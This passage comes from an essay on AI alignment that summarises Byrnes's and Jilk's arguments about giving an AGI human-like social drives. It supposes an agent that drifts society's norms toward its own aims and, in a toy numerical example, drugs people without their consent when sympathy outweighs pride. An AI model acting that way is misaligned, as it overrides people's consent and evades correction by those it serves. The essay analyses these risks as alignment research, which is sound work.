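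The conclusion is reasonable but has very little evidence behind it. It relies heavily on one person's account of his own motives, and he has never held the kind of power in question. His example shows that pride in honesty can exist without fear of disapproval, but not that the pride would last if nobody could ever hold him accountable.

### When one drive overwhelms the other

Even if pride survives, sympathy might gradually override it. Byrnes's pessimist imagines an agent that wants everyone to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to follow society's norms. The agent might slowly change the norms, perhaps without intending to, until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist answers that an agent that cared about norms would notice the pattern and object. He adds that sympathy must have some middle strength at which it affects the agent's choices without overriding everything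 else.

This middle range could depend on the agent's options, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let *s* be the strength of sympathy. Helping people with their consent produces 2 units of happiness and takes 1 unit of effort, so it is worth 2*s* − 1 to the agent. Drugging them without consent produces 6 units of happiness, but the agent spends the same effort and loses 10 units of pride, so it is worth 6*s* − 11. The agent helps people if *s* is above 0.5, but drugs them instead if *s* is above 2.5. Between those two values, it behaves as its makers want.

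Suppose the agent invents a better drug that produces 26 units. Drugging people is then worth 26*s* − 11, which beats helping them whenever *s* is above about 0.42, so no value of *s* makes the agent helpful without also making it drug people. A safe range would reappear if the agent lost more than 12 in pride for using the new drug, but restoring the old upper limit of 2.5 would require a loss of 60.

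Pride would therefore have to grow with the amount of good the agent thought it could do by ignoring people's wishes. Byrnes concludes that this conflict isn't impossible to solve in principle, but that getting the balance wrong is a real danger in practice. He doesn't know what the right balance is.

### Why human-like drives don't make a human

We could predict an agent's behaviour by looking at people if it were human in every respect, but Byrnes warns that no agent will be. An artificial agent probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community. It may think much faster than people do, and it could have ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a human head. Its makers are also unlikely to copy every relevant circuit. Byrnes suggests they might realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that produces most human social behaviour.

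The makers would then need a detailed theory of how innate drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings, and nobody has one. Byrnes doesn't expect greater intelligence alone to help. He gives the example of two brilliant people, the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was by all accounts kind, and the physicist William Shockley, who in Byrnes's view was not a good person at all.

David Jilk and colleagues were more hopeful in 2017. They argued that reasoning about a machine as if it were a person is usually a mistake, but is appropriate and even crucial when the machine copies the essential computations of the human brain. They also suggested that basic drives towards social contact may be necessary for developing intelligence and may help make the machine friendly. Byrnes's point about sociopaths counts against the claim about intelligence, but he agrees that the makers should work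 out how human social drives operate before trying to raise an agent in a loving family.

In *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk argues for building a machine that resembles people as fully as possible, not only in how it perceives the world. He thinks no formula for reward could capture human interests, so he would instead bring the machine up much like a child, with care and support. His proposal would make findings about people more relevant to the agent, including those about how power affects them.

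One of Jilk's co-authors no longer thinks the 2017 approach is enough. He doubts that developers will manage to copy human social instincts, and he points out that people with those instincts behave well partly because of the society around them. In his view, slavery and genocide depended on people with ordinary feelings as well as on psychopaths and mistaken beliefs. Many of these ordinary people persuaded themselves that the victims had started it or weren't really human, and others had doubts but went along because they feared for their families. A powerful agent might have nobody to fear, but it could still persuade itself that the harm it did was justified.
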